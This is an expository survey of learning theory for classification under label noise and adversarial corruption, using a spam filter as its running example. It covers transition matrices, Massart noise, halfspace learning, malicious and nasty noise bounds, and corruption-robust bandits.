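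The other measure is AUC, the probability that a random spam message gets a higher score than a random legitimate one. It obeys the same equation, which makes sense because q rises with p, so sorting messages by either gives the same order. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved both results for a broader family of label errors, and gave evidence that these are essentially the only measures with this property. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) optimizes only these two measures and so needs no estimate of the noise.

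Menon and colleagues also measured balanced error on a standard spam dataset. It was 6.9% with clean training labels and rose to 10.5% after they flipped 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones. The learner was not given these rates and did not correct for the noise. The paper's bounds predict some increase in error of this kind.

But balanced error is often the wrong goal. The classifier that minimizes it flags every message whose p exceeds the overall share of spam. If 1% of the mail is spam, it flags even messages that are 98% likely to be legitimate. A company that wants the fewest mistakes overall needs a threshold of p = 0.5. To find that threshold from noisy labels, it needs to know the difference between the error rates.

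### Many matrices fit the same labels

Suppose the company has unlimited labels from this annotator and finds that q ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 across all kinds of message. This is consistent with her true error rates if p ranges from 0 to 1. But the same labels could be clean, in which case p equals q and the task is ambiguous, since no message is more than 60% likely to be spam.

The right filter depends on which explanation is true. If the labels are noisy, the company should set the threshold at q = 0.35, and if they are clean, at q = 0.5. A message with q = 0.45 is 70% likely to be spam under the first explanation and 45% likely under the second.

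Any ρ₊ up to 0.4 combined with any ρ₋ up to 0.1 also fits, because the resulting values of p all lie between 0 and 1. The right cut could therefore be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.55. Under every such combination, messages below this range are probably legitimate and messages above it are probably spam. Inside the range, the more likely class depends on the combination, and more labels from the same annotator would not show which combination is correct.

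The problem is worse with more classes. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* that a model of the noisy labels, paired with a transition matrix that assumes no noise, always fits the data as well as the true model and matrix do. Infinitely many other pairs may fit equally well.

### Assuming that some items are certain

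The most common way to determine the matrix is to assume that each class has an anchor point, an item that certainly belongs to it. The annotator marks messages that are certainly spam as spam 60% of the time, which gives the first row of her matrix. Messages that are certainly legitimate give the second row. The learner doesn't have to know in advance which messages these are. It trains a model on the noisy labels to predict the probability that a message is labeled spam, then finds the highest and lowest predictions. If they are 0.6 and 0.1, then ρ₊ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and ρ₋ is 0.1.

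With these estimates, the formula puts the cut at q = (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35, halfway between the highest and lowest values of q. Because q rises in a straight line with p, this cut is still right when the assumption fails, provided the most certain spam and the most certain legitimate mail are equally certain, say 90% each. If some messages are certainly legitimate but none is more than 80% likely to be spam, the cut falls at p = 0.4, which is wrong but much closer to the correct 0.5 than the uncorrected cut of 0.8. However, if the labels were clean and the task was ambiguous, the correction would move a correct cut from 0.5 to 0.35 and create new mistakes.

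Anchor points are plausible for spam, since some messages are unmistakably scams. They are much less plausible for predicting loan repayment from an application form. The noisy labels look the same whether or not anchor points exist. For this reason, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, call the assumption that they exist strong and hard to check.

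Even when anchor points exist, estimating the extremes of q requires care. Menon and colleagues recommend using a flexible model, measuring the extremes on a fresh sample, and taking the 1st and 99th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum, which are sensitive to outliers. In their spam experiment with error rates of 20% and 40%, a filter that used estimated rates misclassified 10.8% of messages, compared with 10.3% for one that used the true rates. Neural networks are harder to use for this because they tend to be overconfident. If a network predicts a spam label with probability 0.99 for a message, the method gives an estimate that the annotator misses only 1% of spam.

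### How much data the extremes require

In 2013 Clayton Scott and colleagues proposed a slightly weaker condition called mutual irreducibility, which requires that neither the population of spam nor the population of legitimate mail be a mixture containing the other. Menon and colleagues show that this is equivalent to p coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 across messages, though p may never reach either.

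Mutual irreducibility is enough to identify the matrix, but messages whose class is nearly certain may be so rare that learning is arbitrarily slow. Scott showed in 2015 that the estimation error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, if a nonzero share of the items in each class belong to it with complete certainty.

Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces*, worked out what happens in between. In one of their examples, each item has a score x. Most scores are near zero, and large ones are exponentially rare. The probability of the positive class is

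p = 1/(1 + e^(−τx)),

so it approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, and τ controls how quickly. Only about one item in 300 has a score above 5. At that score p is 0.993 if τ is 1, but only 0.78 if τ is 1/4, so the learner has to look much further into the tail for an item that is nearly certain.

Their general formula gives the best possible worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors, for distributions with the same smoothness and tails as this example. When certainty is common enough that τ is at least 1, the classifier's excess error over the Bayes error shrinks as n^(−1/2), just as it would with clean labels. When certainty is rarer and τ is below 1, not knowing the error rates slows this to n^(−2τ/(3τ + 1)). Reducing the excess error tenfold takes 100 times as much data in the first case, and about 3,200 times as much when τ is 1/4.

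### Choosing the cleanest explanation

Another approach is to choose the explanation in which the clean classes are as distinct as possible. Noise makes different items look more alike. The clearest spam and the clearest legitimate message differ by 1 in p, but only by 0.5 in q. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama train a classifier and a matrix together, and add a term to the loss that favors predictions that are far apart in total variation, which for two classes is the difference in p. In the spam example, their method would stretch the range from 0.1 to 0.6 to fill 0 to 1, giving error rates of 40% and 10%.

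This avoids estimating the matrix from a few overconfident predictions. But the proof still assumes that anchor points exist, and the method would stretch the range in the same way if the labels were clean but the task was ambiguous.

With three or more classes, a learner can recover the transition matrix without anchor points. For three classes, each item's label probabilities can be drawn as a point on a plane, and the rows of the transition matrix are the corners of a triangle that contains all the noisy-label points. *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) chooses the smallest such triangle and proves that it gives the true matrix if the clean-label probabilities are "sufficiently scattered". For three classes, this essentially means that they spread widely enough to surround the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of all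 possible probabilities.

For example, with three classes, it is enough if every pair of classes has some items that are 70% likely to be in the first class and 30% likely to be in the second, and others with those probabilities reversed. Each of these items could belong to either class in the pair but certainly not to the third. An image dataset might well contain animals that are hard to identify as a dog or a cat but are obviously not birds. With two classes there is no third class to exclude, and the condition becomes the anchor-point assumption again, so the method has no advantage for the spam filter.

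### Several labels for each item

Additional labels can replace these assumptions about the task. Suppose two employees, both with the error rates above, independently label every message, and 40% of the mail is spam. Both mark 15% of messages as spam, both mark 55% as legitimate, and they disagree about the remaining 30%. Clean labels would never disagree, however ambiguous the text, so the second label rules out the possibility that the labels are clean.

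Two labels per message still don't determine the error rates by themselves. The same three percentages would result if 60% of the mail were spam and each employee missed half of it but never marked a legitimate message as spam. Adding a third employee distinguishes the two cases, because the share of messages that all three mark as spam is 8.7% under the true rates and 7.5% under the alternative.

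The text of the messages can replace the third label. For messages with a given q, the probability that two independent employees both choose "spam" is 0.7q − 0.06, where 0.7 is the sum of the two entries in the "marked as spam" column, 0.6 and 0.1, and 0.06 is their product. A learner that measures this probability for two kinds of message with different values of q can solve for both entries. This works only because the errors are class-conditional, which means the same two entries apply to every kind of message.

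Researchers disagree about how many labels each item needs as the number of classes grows. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, 2023) require at least 2K − 1 labels per item for K classes, which is three for two classes and 19 for ten. An earlier result requires only three for any number of classes, if every annotator's matrix is invertible. Nguyen et al. object that invertibility is harder to ensure with many classes and difficult to relate to how real annotators behave. For class-conditional noise, though, three seems more relevant, because backward and forward correction already assume an invertible matrix.

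Collecting 1,999 labels for every image in a dataset with 1,000 classes would be impractical, so Nguyen and colleagues generate extra labels from each item's nearest neighbors. This can work when neighbors share a clean label, but in ambiguous tasks similar items may have different clean labels, and the method can wrongly count those differences as annotator errors.

All these counts assume that the labels are independent given the clean label. Li and colleagues study photographs with several tags, such as "fish" and "water", and use the other tags as evidence about errors in one of them. Three noisy tags identify the error rates for one of them if the other two are independent given its correct value, but not if they are dependent. Labels from employees who follow the same misleading guideline are also dependent. In the extreme case, two employees copy a third's labels, so all three agree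 perfectly and the learner estimates error rates of zero, even if the copied labels contain errors.

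## Noise that depends on the example

A transition matrix gives every spam message the same chance of being mislabeled, but annotators recognize a lottery scam at once and often miss a careful imitation of a letter from the bank. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the medical example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one.

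Under such instance-dependent noise, the two error rates of the previous section become functions of the item's features x, written ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x). Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, write the probability of a positive label (here, spam) as

q(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x))p(x) + ρ₋(x)(1 − p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the message really is spam. With enough labels, a learner can measure q(x) for every kind of message. But three unknown numbers lie behind each measurement, and all three can change from one kind of message to the next. Whatever the learner finds out about errors on lottery scams need not hold for bank letters.

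### How close the flip rate may come to one half

Much of the theory assumes that an example's features x determine its correct label, which is then flipped with probability η(x). The main cases differ in how large η(x) may be.

| Case | Limit on the flip probability η(x) | Labels on the worst items |
|---|---|---|
| Massart noise | Never above a bound η, which is below ½ | Mostly right |
| Tsybakov noise | May approach ½, but only on a few items | Barely better than a coin toss |
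| General Massart noise | May equal ½ | A coin toss |
| Unrestricted noise | None | Mostly wrong |

Tsybakov noise describes items near the boundary between the classes, where annotators hesitate. In the version Diochnos gives, the share of items with a flip probability of at least ½ − t is at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), for fixed constants A and α. With A = 1 and α = ½, at most 10% of items have a flip probability of 0.4 or higher, and at most 1% have one of 0.49 or higher.

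### When the best classifier survives

If the flip probability depends on the features but not on the clean label, each example has random classification noise at its own rate η(x). The Bayes classifier therefore doesn't change as long as every η(x) is below ½.

However, the noise can change the ranking of imperfect classifiers. Suppose the labels on 5% of the mail are wrong 45% of the time, and all other labels are right. Filter A misjudges exactly that 5%, while filter B misjudges 2% of the mail elsewhere. A perfect filter would disagree with 2.25% of the labels, A with 2.75%, and B with 4.25%. A therefore scores better than B on the labels, even though it misjudges more mail. The perfect filter still scores best, so the change in ranking matters only if the learner's set of filters doesn't contain a perfect one.

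*Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which the best classifier for the true labels is also the best for the noisy ones. For this to hold on every task, the noise at each item must affect every class equally and spread its errors evenly over the wrong classes. If the features determine the class, it is enough for the correct class to be the most common label at each item.

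Even this weaker condition can fail for a rare subtype. Suppose 2% of the mail is spam disguised as parcel notices, and annotators mark 70% of these messages as legitimate but label everything else correctly. Only 1.4% of all labels are wrong, but a classifier that fits the labels as well as possible marks every fake parcel notice as legitimate, so it misclassifies 2% of the mail. Collecting more labels from the same annotators makes this outcome more likely.

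### Two worlds with the same labels

No method can correct this without further information. In a second, hypothetical world, the parcel notices are all legitimate. They come from a real courier whose style looks suspicious, and annotators mark 30% of them as spam by mistake. In both worlds, 30% of the notices are labeled spam and the rest of the mail is the same. The data have the same distribution, so no number of labels can show which world is real.

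A filter that flags the notices misclassifies all of them in the second world, and passing them instead does the same in the first. Deciding by coin toss misclassifies half of them, on average, in both. Any filter misclassifies at least 1% of the mail in at least one of the two worlds.

Im and Grigas prove more generally that, with unrestricted noise, every learner has an error floor proportional to the average noise rate. Anchor points do not remove this floor, because a message that is certainly spam shows how annotators treat similar messages but not how they treat parcel notices. Requiring ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 for every message does not help either, because both worlds satisfy this common assumption.

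They also put an upper limit on the damage. Suppose a learner picks the rule that disagrees least with the noisy labels. That rule's error exceeds the error of a rule picked from clean labels by at most 3ρ, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. Here ρ is an upper bound on ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x). If ρ is 2%, the noise adds at most 6 percentage points of error. The bound is much less useful when errors are concentrated. For the parcel notices, ρ is 0.7, so the bound is above 100%, although the actual damage is 2%.

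Massart noise requires most labels on every kind of message to be right, which rules out the first world. A learner that assumes Massart noise will therefore conclude that the parcel notices are legitimate. If the first world is the real one, that conclusion is wrong, and the learner can't detect the mistake from the labels.

### Massart noise costs no extra data

Under the Massart assumption, the data determine the best classifier. Learning it also requires no more examples than the standard bound for random classification noise at rate η. Diochnos presents Robert Sloan's argument for this bound when the set of rules is finite and includes a perfect one.

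If chance flips each label with probability η and somebody then restores some of the flipped labels, the result is Massart noise, because restoring labels can only lower an item's flip rate. Each restored label reduces the perfect rule's disagreements with the data by one, and any other rule's by at most one. The perfect rule's lead therefore never shrinks, so a sample that was large enough under random noise is still large enough.

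Even with enough examples, finding the best rule in reasonable time can be hard. Most of the research is about halfspaces, which are rules that predict spam if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. With d features, about d/ε² examples contain enough information to come within ε of the best halfspace. Efficient algorithms have long been able to do this under random classification noise. But the statistical query correction doesn't work for Massart noise, because it subtracts a known share of flipped labels, and under Massart noise that share varies unpredictably between items.

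Sloan posed the problem in 1988. Three decades later, no known efficient algorithm was guaranteed to reach even 49% error when each label had at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

### An algorithm that starts far from the boundary

Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) solved this in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* with a polynomial-time algorithm whose error is at most η + ε, whatever the distribution of the items. Error here means the rate of disagreement with the noisy labels, so the lowest possible error, called OPT, is the average of η(x).

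The algorithm uses a loss that depends on an item's distance D from the halfspace's boundary. The loss is (1 − η)D if the halfspace disagrees with the label and −ηD if it agrees. If the halfspace disagrees with a share e of the labels on some kind of item, the average loss there is

(e − η)D.

For the correct halfspace, e is never above η, so its average loss is zero or negative. The halfspace with the lowest loss must do at least as well. It may still be a bad classifier. Suppose η is 0.3. Half the items lie at distance 0.1, where the halfspace disagrees with 90% of the labels, and half lie at distance 1, where it disagrees with 20%. The average loss is −0.02, although the halfspace disagrees with 55% of all labels. But it is reliable on the distant items, and a zero or negative loss guarantees that some such region exists. The algorithm therefore proceeds in rounds:

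1. Find a halfspace with nearly the lowest loss.
2. Use the labels to find a distance beyond which it disagrees with at most a share η + ε of them.
3. Let this halfspace classify the items beyond that distance, and set them aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining items.

Each round handles a sizable share of the items, so a modest number of rounds is enough. The result is a list of halfspaces, each with its own region. The paper proves that, for any convex loss, minimizing it once over all the data can fail to do better than guessing, so a single round is not enough.

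The guaranteed error can be far above the best possible error, OPT. Suppose the labels on 1% of the mail are each flipped with probability 30%, and all other labels are correct. OPT is then 0.3%, but the algorithm guarantees only an error of about 30%. If 30% of the labels are "spam", a filter that passes everything also has an error of 30%.

### Evidence that the gap is real

Diakonikolas and Kane (2021, *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*) give strong evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do much better. They prove that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times η, even when OPT is far smaller. As η approaches one half, this lower bound approaches η.

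In the proof, only one hidden direction carries information about the label. In every other direction, both classes follow the same Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Along the hidden direction, positive and negative items occupy alternating bands near the center, where all labels are clean. Farther out, the bands widen and overlap, and up to a share η of the labels there are wrong. This overlap allows both classes to have nearly the same mean, variance and higher moments as a Gaussian.

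Someone who knows the secret direction can classify almost every item correctly. An algorithm that is given only averages cannot distinguish the classes unless one of its queries happens to be close to that direction, and the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with the number of features. If no query comes close, the algorithm can do little better than give every item the more common label, which is wrong for a share of items proportional to η. The bands become a halfspace when products of the original features are added as features.

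As with parity, an algorithm that doesn't work from averages could beat the bound, but the only known exceptions Diakonikolas and Kane name are methods based on Gaussian elimination.

### Less data, the same error

Two papers from January 2025 reduced the number of examples that efficient algorithms need, but not the error they guarantee. Both assume a margin γ, meaning that no item lies within distance γ of the correct boundary. The algorithm in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, while earlier efficient algorithms needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³). If γ and ε are both 0.1, that is 10,000 examples instead of 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. With unlimited computing power, about 1,000 would be enough, but there is some evidence that efficient algorithms cannot match that.

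*Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same figure, which matches the best known result for random noise. Its algorithm, the Perspectron, processes one example at a time and moves the weights toward agreement with that example's label. The step is larger for examples near the current boundary. It is also (1 − η)/η times as large when the current halfspace disagrees with the label as when it agrees, which is four times at η = 0.2.

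Algorithms can get close to OPT if the items have a convenient distribution. Polynomial time is enough if the items are Gaussian, the boundary passes through the center and η is below one half. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that works for any boundary and allows flip probabilities of exactly one half. But it needs more examples, about d^(log(1/ε)), and the paper proves that statistical query algorithms cannot do substantially better. The algorithm in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) can reject a dataset, and the proof limits the chance that it accepts one and then returns a halfspace far from the best.

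Reaching OPT doesn't guarantee that a filter has learned the true labels. If annotators label 1% of the mail by tossing a coin, every filter disagrees with half of those labels on average, so a filter can reach OPT and still be wrong about the whole 1%.

### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues allow any number of classes and unrestricted noise. They measure how much the noisy labels reveal at each item. Let p_j and q_j be the probabilities that the clean and noisy labels are class j. The relative signal strength is

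M(x) = min over j of (max q − q_j) / (max p − p_j),

where max p and max q are the largest clean and noisy probabilities, and 0/0 counts as infinite. It compares the lead of the top class among the noisy labels with its lead among the clean ones. If an item certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and its noisy labels have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the signal strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3.

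With two classes, the formula reduces to (q − ½)/(p − ½), or zero if that is negative. Random classification noise gives 1 − 2η everywhere. The parcel notices have a signal strength of zero, because their most common label is the wrong one. So do the messages from the previous section that were 70% likely to be spam but got spam labels only 45% of the time.

Let ε now be the share of items whose signal strength is at most some level κ. Zhu and colleagues study the simplest possible learner, which picks the rule that disagrees least with the noisy labels and ignores the noise altogether. Its expected error exceeds the Bayes error by at most

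ε + (1/κ)√(V/n), up to logarithmic factors,

where n is the number of examples and V measures the complexity of the set of rules. This set must contain the best classifier for the noisy labels.

The proof treats the two groups of items separately. Even if the learner is wrong on every weak-signal item, this adds at most ε to its error on clean labels. On the other items, choosing class j instead of the best class increases the error on noisy labels by max q − q_j. By the definition of signal strength, this is at least κ times the increase in error on clean labels. So on these items, the learner's excess error on clean labels is at most 1/κ times its excess error on noisy labels, which shrinks as the data grow.

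No learner can do much better in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for K classes, every method has an expected excess error of at least

((K − 1)/K)ε + a constant × (1/κ)√(1/n)

on some problem with the same ε and κ. The first term comes from the argument with two worlds, extended to K. On items without a signal, any class could be the true one, and a random guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. With ten classes and ε = 4%, the floor is 3.6%, and ignoring the noise costs at most 4% once data are plentiful.

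This worst-case bound applies to learners that know nothing about how the errors arise. A learner that knows the noise is class-conditional and has the transition matrix can correct the labels on those 70% spam messages, whereas a learner that ignores the noise will fail on them no matter how much data it gets.

Items with a weak but positive signal only slow learning, since enough data will reveal the right class. If the share of items with positive signal strength up to κ grows in proportion to κ, the reducible part of the error is guaranteed to shrink at a rate of n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). At that rate, cutting it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data instead of 100 times.

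### Ignoring the noise in practice

Large neural networks trained directly on noisy labels often memorize the errors. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by taking a network that has learned image features without using the noisy labels, then fitting a linear classifier to those features as if every label were correct.

They tested this on CIFAR-N, which pairs the CIFAR photographs with labels from human annotators. The network was DINOv2, which had been trained on unlabeled images. The table compares the accuracy of their linear classifier with that of ProMix, the strongest specialized noisy-label method they list.

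| Human labels | Linear classifier | ProMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, "Aggregate" | 98.69% | 97.65% |
| CIFAR-10N, "Random 1" | 98.80% | 97.39% |
| CIFAR-10N, "Random 2" | 98.65% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-10N, "Random 3" | 98.67% | 97.52% |
| CIFAR-10N, "Worst" | 95.71% | 96.34% |
| CIFAR-100N | 83.17% | 73.79% |

The linear classifier did best in every case except "Worst", the noisiest of the CIFAR-10N sets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring the noise, because DINOv2's descriptions are already very good. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy depended largely on the choice of network and that more noise hardly reduced it.

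In the "Worst" set, 40.21% of the labels are wrong, but the classifier's error was 4.29%. To see why, Zhu and colleagues trained one linear classifier on clean labels and another on noisy ones, and used their predictions to estimate each image's signal strength. They conjecture that at most 4% of images have no signal. On the rest, the correct class is still the most common label.

### Where the errors fall

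The same number of errors can therefore do very different amounts of damage. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class task are wrong, and the features determine the correct class. If the errors are spread evenly, a learner with enough data can still learn the correct class for every item. If the errors are all on one kind of item and every label of that kind is wrong, the learner misclassifies 5% of items. If just over half the labels are wrong on each of several kinds, it misclassifies almost 10%.

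Oyen, Kucer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. Errors that depend on the features can reduce accuracy at error rates far below the thresholds for evenly spread and class-dependent errors. The most harmful ones create a false class boundary far from the true one, as the mislabeled parcel notices do. Recent methods for handling noisy labels also lost accuracy under this kind of noise.

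Human errors appear to depend on the example. Im and Grigas cite a 2021 statistical test by Chen and colleagues, which found that class-conditional noise does not fit real-world datasets. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues cite research showing that annotators, especially non-experts, often choose at random when an item is hard to classify.

The CIFAR-N results also suggest that the errors aren't evenly spread. Evenly spread errors at a rate of 40% would leave some signal for every image and should barely affect the linear classifier, but its accuracy was about three points lower on "Worst" than on the other CIFAR-10N sets. This doesn't show whether the errors depend on the individual image or only on its class. Either way, the 40% noise rate overstated the damage about tenfold, whereas the 1.4% rate for the parcel notices understated it.

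## Adversarial corruption with a limited budget, in labels and in rewards

The mislabeled parcel notices were an accident, but a spammer with access to the training data would put errors in such places on purpose. Theorists model him as an adversary who knows the correct rule and the learning algorithm, and who chooses the most harmful errors, limited only by a budget. The budget is usually a share η of the training examples when he corrupts labels, and often a total amount of change, C, when he corrupts rewards.

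### What the adversary may see and change

Leslie Valiant introduced the malicious noise model in 1985. Each time the learner requests an example, an adversary can, with probability η, replace it with any instance and any label. The adversary knows which examples the learner has already received but not which will follow.

Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which examples to replace, up to a fraction of about η. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) points out that a malicious adversary can add bad examples but cannot remove good ones, whereas a nasty adversary can do both.

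Under agnostic noise, the adversary changes only labels. Before the learner draws any data, the adversary chooses a labelling rule that disagrees with the correct one on at most a fraction η of items, and all the labels then come from that rule.

An adversary who can change only the labels of randomly chosen examples can do no lasting damage. Diochnos calls this malicious classification noise, and the learner needs no extra data to handle it, as with Massart noise. To do lasting damage, the adversary has to concentrate the errors by choosing which examples to corrupt or which messages to insert.

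### Two truths that produce the same data

Suppose 5% of a company's mail consists of copies of a single invoice, and the learner has to find out whether that invoice is spam. A malicious adversary who controls 1/21 of the data, or about 4.8%, can prevent this by making all of his examples copies of the invoice with the wrong label. Honest copies make up 5% of the other 20/21 of the data, which is also 1/21 of the total. The learner therefore sees the invoice marked "spam" and "legitimate" equally often, whichever label is correct.

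A filter that gives every copy the same label misclassifies 5% of the mail in one of the two cases, however much data the learner collects. In general, if the invoice makes up a share ε of the mail, honest copies arrive at rate (1 − η)ε and false ones at rate η. The two rates are equal when

η = ε/(1 + ε).

Michael Kearns and Ming Li used this argument to prove that no learner can guarantee an error below ε when the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. The result covers higher rates because the adversary can use the surplus to submit honest examples. The theorem applies whenever two possible rules agree on one item and disagree on another. A learner can therefore guarantee an error below 1% only if the malicious noise rate is below 0.99%, whereas under random classification noise it can reach the same accuracy even when 40% of the labels are wrong.

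With nasty or agnostic noise, the adversary can do this to an invoice whose share of the mail is twice his budget. If η is 5% and the invoice makes up 10% of the mail, he reverses the labels on half of the copies. The filter's error is then 10% in one of the two cases, so no filter can guarantee an error below 2η.

As with the parcel notices, tossing a coin for each copy halves the worst-case error. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) derives the lowest error that such randomized rules can guarantee. The table compares these minimum errors with those for fixed rules, with error measured against the correct labels.

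| Noise | Floor for a fixed rule | Floor for a randomized rule | Floors at η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Nasty | 2η | 1.5η | 10% and 7.5% |
| Nasty, if the learner knows how common each message is | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |
| Agnostic | 2η | η | 10% and 5% |

A learner can reach the fixed-rule floors by picking the rule that disagrees least with the data. The lower floors require more complicated methods. For malicious noise, Blanc's learner chooses at random among majority votes, each over at most seven rules. Under nasty noise, a trustworthy sample of unlabeled mail lowers the floor from 1.5η to η, because the adversary can no longer mislead the learner about how common each message is.

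Tossing a coin helps only when the same message keeps recurring. Otherwise, a fixed rule that marks a random half of the disputed messages as spam does about as well. Researchers studying agnostic noise also often measure error against the corrupted labels, and by that measure the rule with the fewest disagreements already reaches the lower bound of η.

### Whether nasty noise is harder than malicious noise

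With unlimited computing power, a learner can reach an error proportional to η under either kind of noise. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2026), Blanc, Huang and colleagues found that the answer for polynomial-time learners depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution of messages.

If the learner works for any distribution of messages, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise. Any such efficient learner that reaches error ε under malicious noise can be turned into one that reaches about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same noise rate η. A nasty adversary replaces examples by removing some and adding others. The learner can already cope with the added examples, and removing examples only changes the distribution of messages, which it can also handle.

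This argument fails if the learner relies on a known distribution, such as one where every string of zeros and ones is equally likely. The gap can then be arbitrarily large if one-way functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. For any factor r, there is a set of rules that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, but for which no efficient learner can predict the labels with even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

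In the construction, some items reveal a secret codeword, with many items for each bit. The labels of all other items look random to anyone who cannot work out a key from the codeword.

- A malicious adversary can't remove the honest examples. If he adds false ones, the learner sees contradictory labels and knows which bits are unreliable.
- A nasty adversary can replace the honest examples, so no contradiction remains. The codeword has few ones, so he can afford to change them all to zeros, and the learner sees only zeros whatever the codeword is.

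Many learners make no use of contradictions and let two opposite labels for the same item cancel out. Against these learners, a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using two false examples for each one the nasty adversary would use, one to cancel an honest example and the other to take its place. Blanc and colleagues prove that an efficient learner of this kind that tolerates malicious noise at rate η can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Their examples of larger gaps between the two rates are artificial, and it is still unknown whether any natural set of rules has one.

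As a safeguard, researchers often train several classifiers on separate parts of the data and keep the one that does best on a held-out part. The paper proves that this procedure can fail under nasty noise, because the adversary can coordinate errors across all the parts, but a more careful version still works.

### When most of the data are corrupted

If the adversary controls half of the data or more, a learner may be unable to give any single useful answer. Suppose a company buys labels from four equally large groups of workers. Each group consistently applies its own definition of spam, and only one definition is right. Each definition perfectly fits the quarter of the data labeled by that group, so the learner cannot tell from the labels which one is correct.

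The learner can still return a list of all four. In list-decodable learning, a share α of the data is clean, and the learner must return a short list of candidates with at least one close to the truth. For classifiers, *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) requires one classifier on the list to be right about nearly all items from the clean source. The idea comes from coding theory. According to *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020), Peter Elias and John Wozencraft proposed in the 1950s that when a message arrives badly garbled, the decoder should list every message that could have produced it. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) names crowdsourcing with mostly unreliable workers as a natural application.

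The list can be short because each candidate has to account for a share α of the data. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, explain this for locating the center of a bell-shaped cloud of points with a spread of 1 in every direction. If the candidate centers are far enough apart, at least half of the cloud around each one lies closer to it than to any other candidate. At least a share α/2 of the data must then lie closest to each candidate, so there can be at most 2/α candidates, or eight if a quarter of the data are clean.

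Greater accuracy requires a much longer list. To guarantee a candidate within distance ε of the true center, Chen and colleagues prove that the list must have about

exp(c · ln²(1/α)/ε²)

entries, where c is a constant, and that a list of this size is enough. If c were 1 and a quarter of the data were clean, the list would need 7 candidates for an error of 1, about 2,200 for an error of 0.5, and over 20 trillion for an error of 0.25. The number of dimensions doesn't affect the length of the list, and more data from the same source cannot shorten it, though a few trusted examples can pick out the right candidate.

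### A budget for changing rewards

Adversaries can attack rewards too. Suppose a website chooses which of several ads to show and counts each click as a reward, while a competitor pays for false clicks. This is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. In 2018, Thodoris Lykouris, Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme proposed a model of such attacks in which the corruption in a round is the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward, and C is the total corruption over all rounds. Regret is still calculated from the true rewards.

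When rewards lie between 0 and 1, an adversary with budget C can always cause regret proportional to C. Suppose everyone clicks on ad A and nobody on ad B, or the reverse, and the website doesn't know which. For the first C rounds, the adversary hides every click. The website sees no clicks in either case, so in at least one case it shows the wrong ad at least half the time, on average, and loses at least C/2 clicks. As in the invoice example, the adversary makes the two cases indistinguishable, but here he can do so only until his budget runs out.

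Standard algorithms can lose far more. Many keep a range of plausible average rewards for each action and choose the action whose range has the highest upper end, which is called optimism under uncertainty. Such an algorithm seldom tries an action again after a few bad results. An adversary who corrupts only the early rounds can therefore make it seldom choose the best action long after the attack has ended. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) describe this damage as irrevocable in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*.

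Corruption multiplied the usual regret in the 2018 bandit algorithm. In 2019, Gupta, Koren and Talwar reduced its effect to an added term proportional to C. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues then moved to reinforcement learning, where the agent acts over several steps in each episode and the adversary can change both the rewards and the states that actions lead to. Their regret bound over T episodes grows as (1 + C)√T + C², leaving out factors such as the number of states. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduced this to √T + C, which matches a lower bound by Wu and colleagues.

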